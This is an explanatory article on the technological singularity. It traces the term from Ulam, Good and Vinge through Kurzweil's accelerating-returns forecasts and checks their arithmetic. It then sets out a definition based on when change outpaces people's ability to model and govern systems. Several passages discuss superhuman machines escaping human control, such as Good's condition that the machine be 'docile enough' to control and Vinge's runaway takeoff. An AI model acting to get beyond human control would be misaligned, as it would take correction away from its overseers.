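# The technological singularity as the point where change outpaces human ability to model and govern

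## Where the word "singularity" came from

The technological singularity is a proposed point in history after which technological change breaks with everything before it. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers developed the idea in the second half of the twentieth century, but they differed on what the break would be. Some meant a break in the pace of change, some meant the loss of people's ability to foresee what comes next, and others meant the arrival of machines that design better machines. They borrowed the name from mathematics and physics, where a singularity is a point at which a description that works everywhere else fails.

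### The mathematical and physical terms

In mathematics, the usual example of a singularity is the point x = 0 for the function 1/x. The function's value is 10 at x = 0.1, 100 at x = 0.01, and 1,000 at x = 0.001. It grows without limit as x approaches zero, and at zero the function has no value. The word also has a wider use that doesn't require anything to become infinite. The absolute value of x (its size without its sign) is 0 at zero, but its graph has a sharp corner there. The slope is −1 on the left and +1 on the right, and there is no slope at the corner. Singularity Weblog lists a dictionary sense that fits this case, a point where a function has no derivative.

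In physics, a singularity is a breakdown in spacetime, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009). The best-known case lies inside a black hole. According to Lumen Learning's *Black Holes*, if the collapsing core of a massive star has more than about three times the mass of the Sun, theory offers nothing that could stop it from collapsing to a point of zero volume and infinite density. Around that point is the event horizon, a boundary that not even light can escape from within. For a black hole with the mass of the Sun, the horizon would have a radius of about three kilometres. An astronaut falling towards the horizon could send radio signals home until she crossed it, but no signal she sent afterwards would reach anyone outside.

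Writers on technology often confuse a black hole's singularity with its event horizon. General relativity breaks down at the singularity but still holds at the horizon, which is the limit of what an outside observer can see. An "event horizon" in history is therefore a limit on foresight, whether or not the events beyond it follow rules.

Much of the literature also depends on exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, so its doubling time is constant. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every two years reaches 32 after ten years and 1,024 after twenty. After t years it is 2^(t/2), which is finite for any t. An exponential curve thus has no singularity in the mathematical sense, unlike some faster kinds of growth whose equations reach infinity at a definite date. It has no special bend either, since the apparent "knee" moves when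 the graph's scale changes. Dating a singularity from an exponential curve therefore requires something more, such as a threshold that matters for some other reason.

### From von Neumann to Vinge

Histories of the term usually start with *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary of the Hungarian-born mathematician who founded game theory and did early work on computing machines. In it, his friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it brought to human life. Ulam wrote that these seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form.

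Ulam's account is weak evidence for what von Neumann thought. It is one sentence, with no date or quotation marks, so the wording may be Ulam's own, and it does not mention intelligent machines. "Essential singularity" is also a mathematical term for a point near which a function settles towards no value, finite or infinite. The function e^(1/x) has one at zero: at x = 0.1 it is about 22,000, and at x = −0.1 it is about 0.00005. Both men knew this meaning, but the sentence is too short to show whether either intended it. Ulam also cautioned that von Neumann, though right about most of the events that led to the Second World War, had been wrong to think another calamity extremely likely soon after it.

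The statistician I. J. Good described a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966; many later writers date it to 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

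Good's claim about the "last invention" held only if the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers often leave out this condition. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Anders Sandberg, 2009) ends its quotation just before it, as does the collection of Good's sayings at organism.earth. The omission changes the argument, because Good's full sentence makes the machine's benefit depend on whether people can govern it.

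Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, gave the idea its present name. By his own account, he first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, and he put the idea in print in January 1983, in a short column for the magazine *Omni*. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes the main passage in its *Singularity* entry. Once people create intelligences greater than their own, Vinge wrote, history will reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He drew his evidence from writing fiction, where an author who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to slow progress enough for the world to remain intelligible.

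Other writers soon used the word more loosely. The same dictionary quotes a 1989 story by Marc Stiegler, which explains the singularity without mentioning a superhuman mind, as a time when technology changes so fast that "the effort to keep up with the change will overwhelm us".

Vinge set out his own version at length in a paper for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored in March 1993. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, a slightly changed text for *Whole Earth Review*, named four routes to greater-than-human intelligence:

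- computers that are themselves superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that, together with their users, amount to a superhuman intelligence;
- links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

In 1993, Vernor Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based the forecast on the steady improvement of computer hardware over the preceding decades, because the first three of the four routes he described needed better hardware.

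Vinge based his case for a sharp break on an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection works. People can simulate possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection could. A mind that ran such simulations much faster still would repeat the jump, with people in the animals' position. Vinge called this "a point where our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and a runaway "beyond any hope of control". The 1993 text therefore includes the loss of both models and control, but as consequences of superhuman intelligence.

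Vinge insisted on that order. He thought von Neumann had been speaking of normal progress, whereas for Vinge superhumanity was the essence of the singularity. Without it, he wrote in a parenthesis, the world would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Technology that people cannot absorb is very close to what Stiegler had called the singularity four years earlier.

Vinge softened his claim about foresight over the years. In a January 1995 *Wired* interview, partly reproduced by Elon University, he said he chose the word because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". Three years later, in *Singularity*, a reply to a mailing list, Vinge (1998) claimed only that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier advances. In slides for a conference talk in September 2005, Vinge (2005) was more exact and offered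 two analogies. In the mathematical one, a singularity is a place where some regularity is lost, such as the corner in the graph of the absolute value, and not necessarily where anything becomes infinite. In the physical one, the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is less knowable than what came before. Because "less knowable" is a matter of degree, this weaker claim is easier to defend, but it also makes the singularity harder to date.

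The slides also describe two speeds at which the change could happen. A "hard takeoff" might take less than 100 hours, without obvious warning. A "soft takeoff" would take years, and people might dispute when it had begun and ended. Vinge allowed that the transition might not happen at all, and offered as a possible reason a mock law that the maximum possible effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of hardware. If so, each doubling of hardware power would add the same fixed amount to that maximum, and exponential progress in chips would yield only steady gains in what computers can do.

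### Three senses of one word

These texts use "singularity" for three different ideas. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on artificial intelligence, separated them into "schools" and gave each a modest core claim and a strong claim.

| Sense | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much is coming | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so people can date new technologies fairly precisely | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart |
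| Unpredictability (the "event horizon") | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will differ in kind | Predicting a superhuman mind takes a mind at least as capable, so the future after it is absolutely unpredictable | Vernor Vinge |
| Self-improving intelligence (the "intelligence explosion") | Smarter minds can make themselves smarter still, in a feedback loop | The loop runs away and produces minds far above the human level before it meets physical limits | I. J. Good, Yudkowsky |

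Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone might describe the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That forecast contradicts the strong form of unpredictability, which rules out any such description. It also contradicts the strong intelligence explosion, in which progress would outpace Moore's law once faster minds took over the work.

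The last two strong claims each have a weak point. Yudkowsky illustrated unpredictability with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. He argued that to know where it will move, one must play at its level. But a beginner who cannot predict any of its moves can still be confident that it will beat him, so it is sometimes possible to predict the outcome without knowing the steps. Yudkowsky compared the explosion to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement must trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is 0.9, a first improvement leads to about nine more in total and the process dies out. If it is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone produces about 117 improvements. Good explained why there might be a loop, but did not establish whether the average is above 1.

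Sandberg's survey lists nine meanings of the word, from accelerating change to literally infinite progress, which few if any people think plausible. He complained that the word had led critics to assume a mathematical infinity was involved and to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. His three main groupings match Yudkowsky's but don't independently confirm them, since Sandberg cites Yudkowsky's essay and credits the grouping to earlier work by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

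Most of Sandberg's nine definitions leave room for a singularity without superintelligence. Under "prediction horizon", rapid change alone can make the future impossible to predict, as can superhuman intelligence. Under "complexity disaster", growing complexity and interconnection increase both payoffs and instability, until a crisis forces the system to behave differently. Superintelligence could also arrive without any acceleration. In a simple model Sandberg describes, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises at a steady rate. People notice little while the machines are far below them, and when the machines overtake them, it looks like a sudden leap.

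Ulam used "singularity" in print 25 years before Vinge's column, in a sentence about accelerating progress. Yudkowsky credited Vinge with coining the word and therefore held that the event-horizon sense is the original one. But Vinge himself said in a 2001 interview that the fundamental reason for the singularity is that technology creates something smarter than people. Who printed the word first therefore does not settle which meaning is correct, and writers still define the term in different ways.

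In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil defined the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid, and its impact so deep, that it irreversibly transforms human life (quoted in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*). Under the governance definition, it is the point where change outpaces human ability to model and govern the systems people depend on.

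## Kurzweil's singularity: accelerating returns, merger and 2045

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, defined the singularity by the pace of technological change and how deeply that change alters human life. Like Good and Vinge, he expected machines to overtake human intelligence before that point. He also expected people to merge with those machines, so that civilisation would remain human even after most of its thinking took place outside biological brains. He dated the singularity to 2045, based on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that technological progress speeds up further progress, so that its rate grows exponentially.

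### How the law works

The law is older than the book. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, an essay for his own website, described a process that runs roughly as follows:

1. People use the best methods of one stage to create the next. Engineers, for example, design new chips on computers that run on the previous generation of chips.
2. Because the tools improve each time, the rate of progress rises exponentially.
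3. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more money and effort into it, so the rate of exponential growth rises too.
4. Each particular method, which Kurzweil calls a paradigm, eventually runs out of room for improvement. A different method then takes over and growth continues.

His best evidence comes from computing. Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century by their speed per $1,000, in constant dollars. He estimated that speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. The machines belong to five paradigms: the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census, then relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law covers only the last. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019, when transistor parts would be a few atoms wide, and he named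 three-dimensional circuits as the successor.

### The equations

The essay includes a small mathematical model of the loop. V is the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. Kurzweil makes two assumptions:

- V = C1 × W, so computing power is proportional to knowledge;
- W = C2 × (the integral of V from time 0 to t), so knowledge accumulates, and it accumulates faster when computers are better.

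W grows at the rate C2 × V under the second assumption. Since V is C1 × W, that rate equals C1 × C2 × W, a fixed percentage of W, so W grows exponentially. If r is C1 × C2, then W = W0 × e^(rt), where W0 is the knowledge people start with, and V grows in proportion to W. If r is 0.35 a year, V doubles about every two years.

Kurzweil then adds spending on computing, N, which also grows exponentially, in proportion to e^(kt). Knowledge, W, now grows in proportion to N × V, at a rate of r × e^(kt) × W. Its percentage growth rate, r × e^(kt), therefore rises exponentially, and the solution is W = W0 × e^((r/k) × (e^(kt) − 1)). Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth. If r is 0.35 and spending doubles every twenty years, V at first doubles about every two years. After twenty years it doubles every year, and after forty it doubles every six months.

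Kurzweil's derivation ends with the formula V = Ca × (Cb^(Cc × t))^(Cd × t), which he wrongly describes as a double exponential. Multiplying out the powers leaves t² in the exponent, which gives growth faster than an exponential but slower than a double exponential. The error does not affect his argument, because his starting equations do lead to a double exponential when solved correctly.

The assumption that computing power is proportional to knowledge matters much more. If V rose only with the square root of W, the same loop would make V grow by an equal amount each year. If V rose with the square of W, V would become infinite at a definite date. Kurzweil considers proportionality conservative, because independent innovations multiply one another's effects. But this assumption builds exponential growth into the model, so only data can show whether the assumption is right.

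He also fitted a formula to the twentieth-century data:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

This formula gives 0.00001 for 1900 and about 2.5 billion for 2000, while the doubling time falls from about four years to a little over one. Between 2005 and 2023, it gives an improvement of roughly 220,000-fold. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as when the 2005 book appeared, a doubling about every sixteen months. Growth was still exponential and rapid, but the improvement was about a twentieth of what the formula gives. The doubling time also lengthened, whereas double exponential growth requires it to shorten. Kurzweil's figures therefore support the basic feedback loop better than the claim that growing resources keep speeding it up.

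The difference greatly affects long-range forecasts. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he said that computing power per dollar had risen a billionfold since his student days and would do so again in the next 25 years. A billionfold rise in 25 years requires a doubling every ten months. With a doubling every sixteen months, it would take about forty years.

### Twenty thousand years of progress in a century

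Kurzweil extended the law from computers to technology as a whole. He believed the overall rate of progress was doubling every decade, so he concluded that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, with the first hundred years' worth taking 25 years.

Crediting each decade with the rate it reaches at its end reproduces these figures. The first decade counts double, the second fourfold and the next five years eightfold, which gives 10×2 + 10×4 + 5×8 = 100 years of progress. Over ten decades, the same method gives 20,460 years. If the rate instead rises as a smooth exponential, both totals are about a third lower.

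| Assumption | Progress in 25 years | Progress in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 25 years | 100 years |
| Rate doubles every decade, rising smoothly | about 67 years | about 14,800 years |
| Rate doubles every decade, each decade credited with its closing rate | 100 years | about 20,000 years |

The unit matters more than the rounding, because no instrument measures a "year of progress" the way a clock measures the speed of a chip. Kurzweil describes the doubling as a halving of the time between paradigm shifts, so the estimate depends on which events count as shifts.

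Kurzweil's evidence is a chart of milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. For each event, he plots the time until the next one against how long ago it happened. Both scales are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the time by ten. The points lie close to a straight line. The gaps shrink from two billion years, between the origin of life and the first complex cells, to fourteen years, between the personal computer and the Web.

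An author who chooses the milestones could choose ones that fit the trend. Kurzweil answered this objection in the 2005 book by plotting fifteen lists, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. They showed the same trend with more scatter. The physicist Theodore Modis, who had compiled two of the lists, grouped the events into 28 clusters, which also followed the line. Plotting these lists addresses the charge that Kurzweil's own choices produced the trend, but it doesn't remove a bias that all the compilers may share, since each looked back from the present and knew recent events in more detail than remote ones.

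According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, a book chapter critical of Kurzweil, the straight line in his chart shows a countdown to the present on a logarithmic scale, not an exponential trend. Suppose a historian lists events from 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years before she writes. The gaps between them are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, which fall on a straight line in Kurzweil's chart. A historian who followed the same rule in 1900 would have drawn the same line, ending in 1900. Under exponential acceleration, if gaps between milestones had halved every decade, they would have been about a million times as long two centuries ago as they are now. Kurzweil allows that the doubling was slower in the past, but then the chart cannot establish the present rate. It shows that people list more events per century the closer they come to their own time, which is consistent with real acceleration but does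 not measure it.

### Exhausted technologies and smooth curves

Single technologies tend to follow S-curves, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up, then levels off near some limit. Critics of long-range forecasts often cite rabbits in a new habitat, which multiply until food and space run out. Kurzweil accepts that any one paradigm levels off in this way, and he treats Moore's law as an S-curve. But he claims that a new curve starts when the old one flattens, as happened four times in computing before 2001. He also argues that the process as a whole has much looser limits than a rabbit population, because each stage supplies more powerful tools for the next. He estimates that the physical limits of matter and energy will not restrain computing until after this century.

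A chain of S-curves produces exponential growth only if successive paradigms improve performance at a steady rate. If each one lasts twenty years and improves performance a thousandfold, performance doubles every two years. If the next two also last twenty years each but bring only hundredfold and tenfold improvements, the doubling time lengthens to three years and then six, even though each new technology arrived on schedule. Four past replacements are some evidence that a fifth will come, but little evidence of how large its gains will be.

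The AI researcher Toby Walsh argued in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that the gains from self-improvement may well shrink. If each generation of an AI system improves by only half as much as the one before, it can keep improving for ever without exceeding twice its original intelligence. The problems may also become harder faster than the machines improve. Walsh cites the "complexity brake" described by the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, in which the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need for each further step. Walsh also distinguished the ability to perform a task from the ability to improve one's own way of learning. His evidence was that deep learning, the method behind most AI advances of the time, had not improved its own algorithms, though we cannot infer from this what later systems can do. He expected superhuman AI within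 30 or 40 years but doubted that its growth would be runaway.

Kurzweil (2005), in *A singularity q + a*, explained why the curves should stay smooth even though nobody can predict which company or design will win. He compared technology to a gas, in which the path of one molecule is practically impossible to predict but the laws of thermodynamics reliably describe the whole. The comparison shows how steady averages can arise from chaotic parts, but engineers, unlike molecules, read forecasts and can act on them. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil mentions that Randy Isaac of IBM saw Moore's law as a set of industry expectations and goals. If Isaac is right, the curve was smooth partly because companies planned to stay on it, and it could bend when they no longer found that possible or worth the cost.

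### The dates 2029 and 2045

Walsh points out that an exponential curve has no singular point that could supply a date. The computer scientist Ed Felten makes the same objection in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post on the blog of Princeton's technology-policy centre, CITP. A literal singularity would need a doubling time that shrinks to zero, and Felten knew of no theoretical reason to expect that from machine intelligence. Even in Kurzweil's double exponential, the doubling time keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Felten added that almost nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. In a comment on the post, Paul Christiano objected that human population once did, as its growth rate rose from about 0.001% a year to 1%.

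Kurzweil accepts the mathematical objection. In the 2005 book, he wrote that growth rates would stay finite but become so extreme that the changes would appear to rupture history, at least to people without enhancement. In 2024, he called the word "singularity" a metaphor. Felten and Walsh therefore refute only the literal meaning of the name, not the forecast. Kurzweil has repeatedly described the present as a turning point on the curve. In 2001, he put computing about halfway across a chessboard on which the grains of rice double with each square. In 2005, he saw technology reaching the "knee of the curve", and in 2024 he wrote that the steep part had begun in the early 2020s. The position of such a turning point depends on the scale of the graph, so he needed another way to choose 2045.

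He chose a quantity. In the 2005 questions and answers, Kurzweil said that the nonbiological intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote. His other figures show roughly where such a number could come from:

- One human brain performs about 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, by his 2001 estimate: 100 billion neurons, times 1,000 connections each, times 200 calculations per second.
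- Ten billion brains, his round figure for the whole human race, perform 2 × 10^26.
- By about 2049, according to the 2001 essay, $1,000 would buy that much computing.
- At that price, a trillion dollars would buy a billion times as much. In 2005 he put the computer industry's total revenue at more than a trillion dollars.

This rough reconstruction gives a date within a few years of 2045. It also shows why Kurzweil regards the date as robust. If computing power doubles every year, underestimating the brain's computing power by a factor of ten delays the result by little more than three years.

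The date is much more sensitive to the choice of threshold. At the same doubling rate, a millionfold threshold instead of a billionfold one would be reached ten years earlier, in 2035. In *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, AI Impacts questions the choice of a billion, since the events Kurzweil predicts for the early 2030s would already be profoundly disruptive. His descriptions of 2045 have also changed. In *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045*, Galeon and Reedy (2017) quote him as expecting people to multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI. In the 2024 book, he wrote of extending minds "many millions-fold" by the same year.

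Kurzweil also kept the date when hardware progress slowed. Forty doublings in computing from 2005 would finish in 2045 at one a year, but not until about 2058 at one every sixteen months. In *When Humans & Machines Merge*, the journalist David Kushner reports that Kurzweil, asked whether he could be wrong, allowed that the singularity might take "a few years longer".

The other date, 2029, is easier to test. Since 1999, Kurzweil has predicted that by then a computer will pass the Turing test, in which judges exchange text messages with a machine and people and try to tell which is which. He has bet on this with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules he considers harder than most versions of the test. He stood by the date in a *Guardian* interview about the 2024 book, according to PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045*.

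Other forecasters have moved towards Kurzweil's prediction of human-level AI by 2029. He cites a 2018 survey in which AI experts expected it around 2060. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the consensus was between the 2040s and the 2050s when he was writing early drafts of his book. By May 2022 it matched his 2029, and it later fell as low as 2026. But AI has not developed the way Kurzweil expected. In 2005 he thought researchers would scan the brain, build effective models of all its regions by the mid-2020s, and use what they learned to create human-level AI. Nobody has produced such a model of the whole brain, and the language models that changed expert opinion came mainly from training large neural networks on text. If 2029 proves correct, it will therefore be weak evidence for his reasoning.

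His wider record is mixed. *Machines of Loving Grace* credits him with predicting in 1990 that a computer would beat people at chess by 2000, which happened in 1997. His 2009 claim that medicine would be able to return him to a biological age of forty by 2024 was wrong. He put his own accuracy at 86% in 2010, but some independent estimates are much lower.

### Merger as the answer to incomprehension

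Kurzweil's singularity includes the loss of understanding and control that is central to the governance definition. In the 2001 essay, he wrote that progress would become so fast that it would "rupture our ability to follow it" and "literally get out of our control". He added that there is clearly a point at which unenhanced humans can no longer think fast enough to keep up. In the 2005 questions and answers, he defined the singularity as the point when technical progress becomes too fast for unenhanced human intelligence to follow.

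The word "unenhanced" points to Kurzweil's solution, which is for people to merge with their technology. In the 2005 book, he described billions of nanobots, or microscopic robots, working in the capillaries of the brain and linking its neurons to nonbiological intelligence. In the 2024 version, he expects brain–computer interfaces to connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain responsible for abstract thought, to computers in the cloud during the 2030s. He writes that people cannot comprehend such a radical shift with their present intelligence, but that they will enhance their thinking quickly enough to adapt. The merger is also a reply to critics who say that acceleration must stop once it outruns human thought, since on his account human thought will speed up too.

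To show how much, he imagines a thousand scientists who are each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and think a thousand times faster. A year for them would be like a millennium. At a million times the speed, he says, an hour would bring a century of progress. The arithmetic is correct, since a million hours is about 114 years, but he counts thinking time as progress. An experiment that needs six months for cells to grow would still take six months, so research would speed up only to the extent that slow thinking had been delaying it.

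The merger also has to happen in time. Kurzweil expects human-level AI by 2029 and the connection of brains to the cloud during the 2030s. If he is right about both, people with ordinary brains will live for some years alongside machines that match or exceed them, and will have to build safe interfaces during that period. Delays in brain surgery or implant approval would lengthen that period while the machines kept improving.

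Even a successful merger might not preserve human understanding in the ordinary sense. Kurzweil treats the biological brain as having a fixed capacity. He expects the nonbiological part of the mind to have thousands of times that capacity once the two are connected, and millions of times by 2045. The machine part would then do nearly all the work of keeping up with change, so whether people were still following events would depend on whether that part counted as them. Kurzweil says it does, and writes that future machines "will be human, even if they are not biological". Someone who rejects that view of identity could accept all his technical forecasts and still conclude that human beings had lost track of events.

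Kurzweil offers less to people who remain unenhanced. He expects superhuman intelligences to look after them like devoted servants, using a trivial part of their capacity. In an imagined conversation in the 2005 book, a woman named Molly worries that her virtual assistant will keep her "happy and in the dark". A machine from 2048 tells her that she can understand what it is doing if she really wants to, but she would have to become enhanced first. Kurzweil is also not confident about what such minds will do. NZ Herald quotes him as saying that "we can't anticipate" something thousands or millions of times more powerful than the brain.

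Quick minds would not be enough to govern the change, because laws and public bodies move at their own pace. In the 2005 book, Kurzweil listed "The Unbearable Slowness of Social Institutions" among the criticisms to answer, under the likelihood of government regulation. More broadly, he holds that institutions will not stop the technology. In the 2001 essay, he argued that economic competition drives it, and that halting it would mean repealing capitalism. In the 2005 questions and answers, he added that giving up dangerous technologies would push the work underground and leave responsible scientists without the tools to defend against them. He preferred to invest in defences, and told the US Congress that it should fund a rapid-response system against new viruses.

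These arguments about whether governments could halt the technology do not show that governments could keep it within chosen limits while it accelerates. By 2024, Kurzweil listed the political challenges alongside the scientific ones and wrote that human survival is in question if people fail to meet them. He also wrote that for some tasks technology already produces results "that exceed what we can understand", years before he expects anyone to merge with it.

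## The definition by human ability to model and govern

The governance definition places the singularity at the point where change outpaces human ability to model and govern the systems people depend on. People can model a system if they can describe it well enough to predict or explain what it will do. They can govern it if they can act in time to keep it within chosen limits, through law, institutions or technical control. Kurzweil also expected progress to become too fast for unenhanced people to follow, but he treated this as a by-product of superhuman machines. Under the governance definition, machines smarter than people could cause the singularity, but so could any other change that is fast enough.

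### The comparison behind the definition

The definition compares two lengths of time. The shelf life (S) of a model or rule is how long it stays accurate enough to use while the system changes. The revision time (R) is how long people take to work out a better one, agree on it and put it into effect.

Suppose officials need five years to replace a rule, and they base the new rule on a description of the system as it is when they start. If that description holds for twenty years, the rule is useful for fifteen years after it takes effect, and the ratio R/S is 0.25. If it holds for five years, the rule is obsolete on its first day, and the ratio is 1. If it holds for only two years, the rule has been obsolete for three years by its first day, and the ratio is 2.5. The next rule will also be obsolete when it takes effect. The governance definition applies once the ratio for the systems people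 depend on rises above 1 and stays there.

The ratio does not reflect lawmakers' influence over S, which they have because a rule in general terms, such as a duty to take reasonable care, can outlast many generations of machines. It also does not show that modelling and governing can fail separately. Astronomers can predict eclipses to the second but cannot prevent them. Share prices have always been hard to predict, so if unpredictability were enough, the stock market would always have been a singularity. The definition therefore has to require that people lose control they once had, not merely that they face something they cannot foresee.

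### Earlier versions of the idea

The journalist Alvin Toffler described an early version, in which the limit lies in the individual. He coined "future shock" in a 1965 magazine article and made it the title of a 1970 bestseller. Kirkus Reviews (1970) gives his definition as the "shattering stress and disorientation" people suffer from too much change in too short a time. Toffler argued that people can absorb only so much change and that the limits are "discoverable" (quoted in APF Compass' *Future Shock Revisited*, 2015). Change beyond those limits overloads both the body's adaptive systems and people's decision-making. According to Slaughter (2001), Toffler concluded that societies as well as individuals had to learn to manage change, which meant bringing technological innovation under some form of collective control.

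Stress, however, is a poor measure of whether people can govern. Gioia's *In 1970, Alvin Toffler Predicted the Rise of Future Shock* argues that the opposite of Toffler's forecast happened and people became numb. Numb people may be coping well or may have stopped paying attention, and their feelings don't show which. *Future Shock* (1974), an unsigned essay in the computer files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, argues that technology can change greatly while daily life does not. Whether electricity comes from coal or uranium makes no difference to someone pressing a light switch, but it makes a great difference to whoever has to regulate the power station. The load on institutions can therefore rise while most people notice nothing, and it can also stay flat while they feel rushed.

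The political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon placed the limit in the supply of ideas rather than in the nervous system. *The Ingenuity Gap* (Homer-Dixon, 1995) defines ingenuity as ideas applied to practical social and technical problems, and compares how much of it a society requires with how much it gets. The requirement is the minimum that keeps people as satisfied as they are now, despite growing scarcity. The supply is what the society actually delivers, which depends on someone thinking of a solution and then on others carrying it out. Market failure, social friction, shortages of capital and limits on science can each reduce the supply. Homer-Dixon was writing about poor countries short of cropland, water or forests, where he thought scarcity could raise the requirement and reduce the supply at the same time.

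Homer-Dixon (2000) later applied the idea to the whole world in *The Ingenuity Gap*, a book with the same title as the paper. It describes a world of soaring complexity, unpredictability and pace, in which the need for ingenuity is rising rapidly and the supply is inadequate. In describing the book on his website, he warns that people may soon lose control of a world that "increasingly exceeds our grasp", which is very close to the governance definition. According to a Carnegie Endowment (2000) summary of a talk he gave in November 2000, human creativity is nearly infinite, and the shortfalls arise in creating, implementing and delivering solutions. A country may therefore know what to do about a problem and still fail to do it.

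In Homer-Dixon's account, institutions both require ingenuity and help supply it. Research bodies, markets and effective governments are products of what he calls social ingenuity, and without them a society also produces less technical ingenuity. A state that falls behind in reforming its institutions therefore loses some of its ability to catch up. The account is weak on measurement. Homer-Dixon said in 1995 that he had no precise measure of ingenuity, and his definition counts ideas regardless of quality, so a hundred bad proposals count for more than one good one.

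The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa argued in *Social Acceleration*, published in German in 2005, that the parts of a modern society speed up at different rates and fall out of step. Democratic politics cannot accelerate as much as markets or technology, because citizens need time to inform themselves, argue and form majorities. Rosa also defined the speed of social change by how long past experience remains a reliable guide to the future, which is close to the shelf life S. If he is right, R has a minimum while S can keep shrinking, which is the best structural reason to expect the ratio to pass 1. That minimum may be lower than it seems, though, since parliaments can pass emergency laws within days and leave the details to specialised agencies.

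### Bad models and overloaded institutions

In *A World of Views*, Veitas and Weinbaum (2014) added an explanation of why a society that falls behind could fall further behind. They describe society as a network of people, organisations and machines that regulates itself through feedback. Better models let people change their surroundings more effectively, and the changed surroundings then require new models. In their example, knowing how to raise crops allowed people to settle. The settlements grew, and their inhabitants then had to work out how to store food, forecast the weather and manage waste. For most of history this loop expanded human knowledge.

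Veitas and Weinbaum think that modelling now lags behind the change it helps to produce. Policies based on unreliable models destabilise the system further, which makes the next model less reliable still. They give three reasons why the models fail:

- Analysts simplify by ignoring minor variables, but in a system full of feedback almost any variable can matter. They must choose between a model too complicated to help and a simple one that is wrong, and policymakers usually prefer the simple one.
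- Forecasts extend past patterns, and rapid change breaks the patterns.
- Samples mislead. The average height of 1,000 people gives a good idea of how tall anyone can be, but no sample of fortunes reveals how rich the richest person is. Wealth, influence and the reach of a news story all vary in this extreme way.

Veitas and Weinbaum illustrate the danger with a stock-market crash. A share price slips by chance, traders predict a further fall and sell, and their sales cause the fall they predicted. People's models thus help drive the system out of control. The example shows that this mechanism exists, but not that it has become more common. They qualify their claim that modelling lags behind with "it seems" and don't measure the lag. They also give no case for their statement that simpler models once formed the basis of effective governance.

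They propose depending less on prediction. They observe that evolution runs countless small experiments, discards the failures and builds on the few successes, and they want societies to do the same through many small, overlapping coalitions instead of fixed hierarchies. People would still be governing, because they would keep systems within limits by selection instead of foresight. But this works only if failures stay small, and elsewhere in the paper they argue that a closely connected world turns local failures into global ones. With a lethal virus or a financial system that everyone shares, a single failure could leave no chance to try again.

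Veitas and Weinbaum also use "Singularity" for the arrival of machines that surpass human intelligence, and call the present condition the "brink" of it. Brad Allenby of Arizona State University went further in *Governance In The Time Of The Technological Singularity* (2021). He wrote that even without the classic singularity scenario, change could become fast and wide enough to make most existing institutions fail, and that this may be what the singularity looks like in the real world. He offered this as a scenario to think through, not as a prediction.

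Allenby treats people, institutions and cultures as mechanisms for processing information. In his account, they developed while the information they had to handle grew linearly, and exponential growth overwhelms them. Individuals have limited time and energy, so they rely on quick intuition and their group's opinions instead of slow, deliberate reasoning. Laws fail for a different reason, which is that they assume the conditions of the time when they were written. Allenby's example is the free-speech clause of the US Constitution, written when information was scarce, communication was slow and the national government was the main power to restrain. Private platforms now decide much of who gets heard through their terms of service, and the clause does not bind them.

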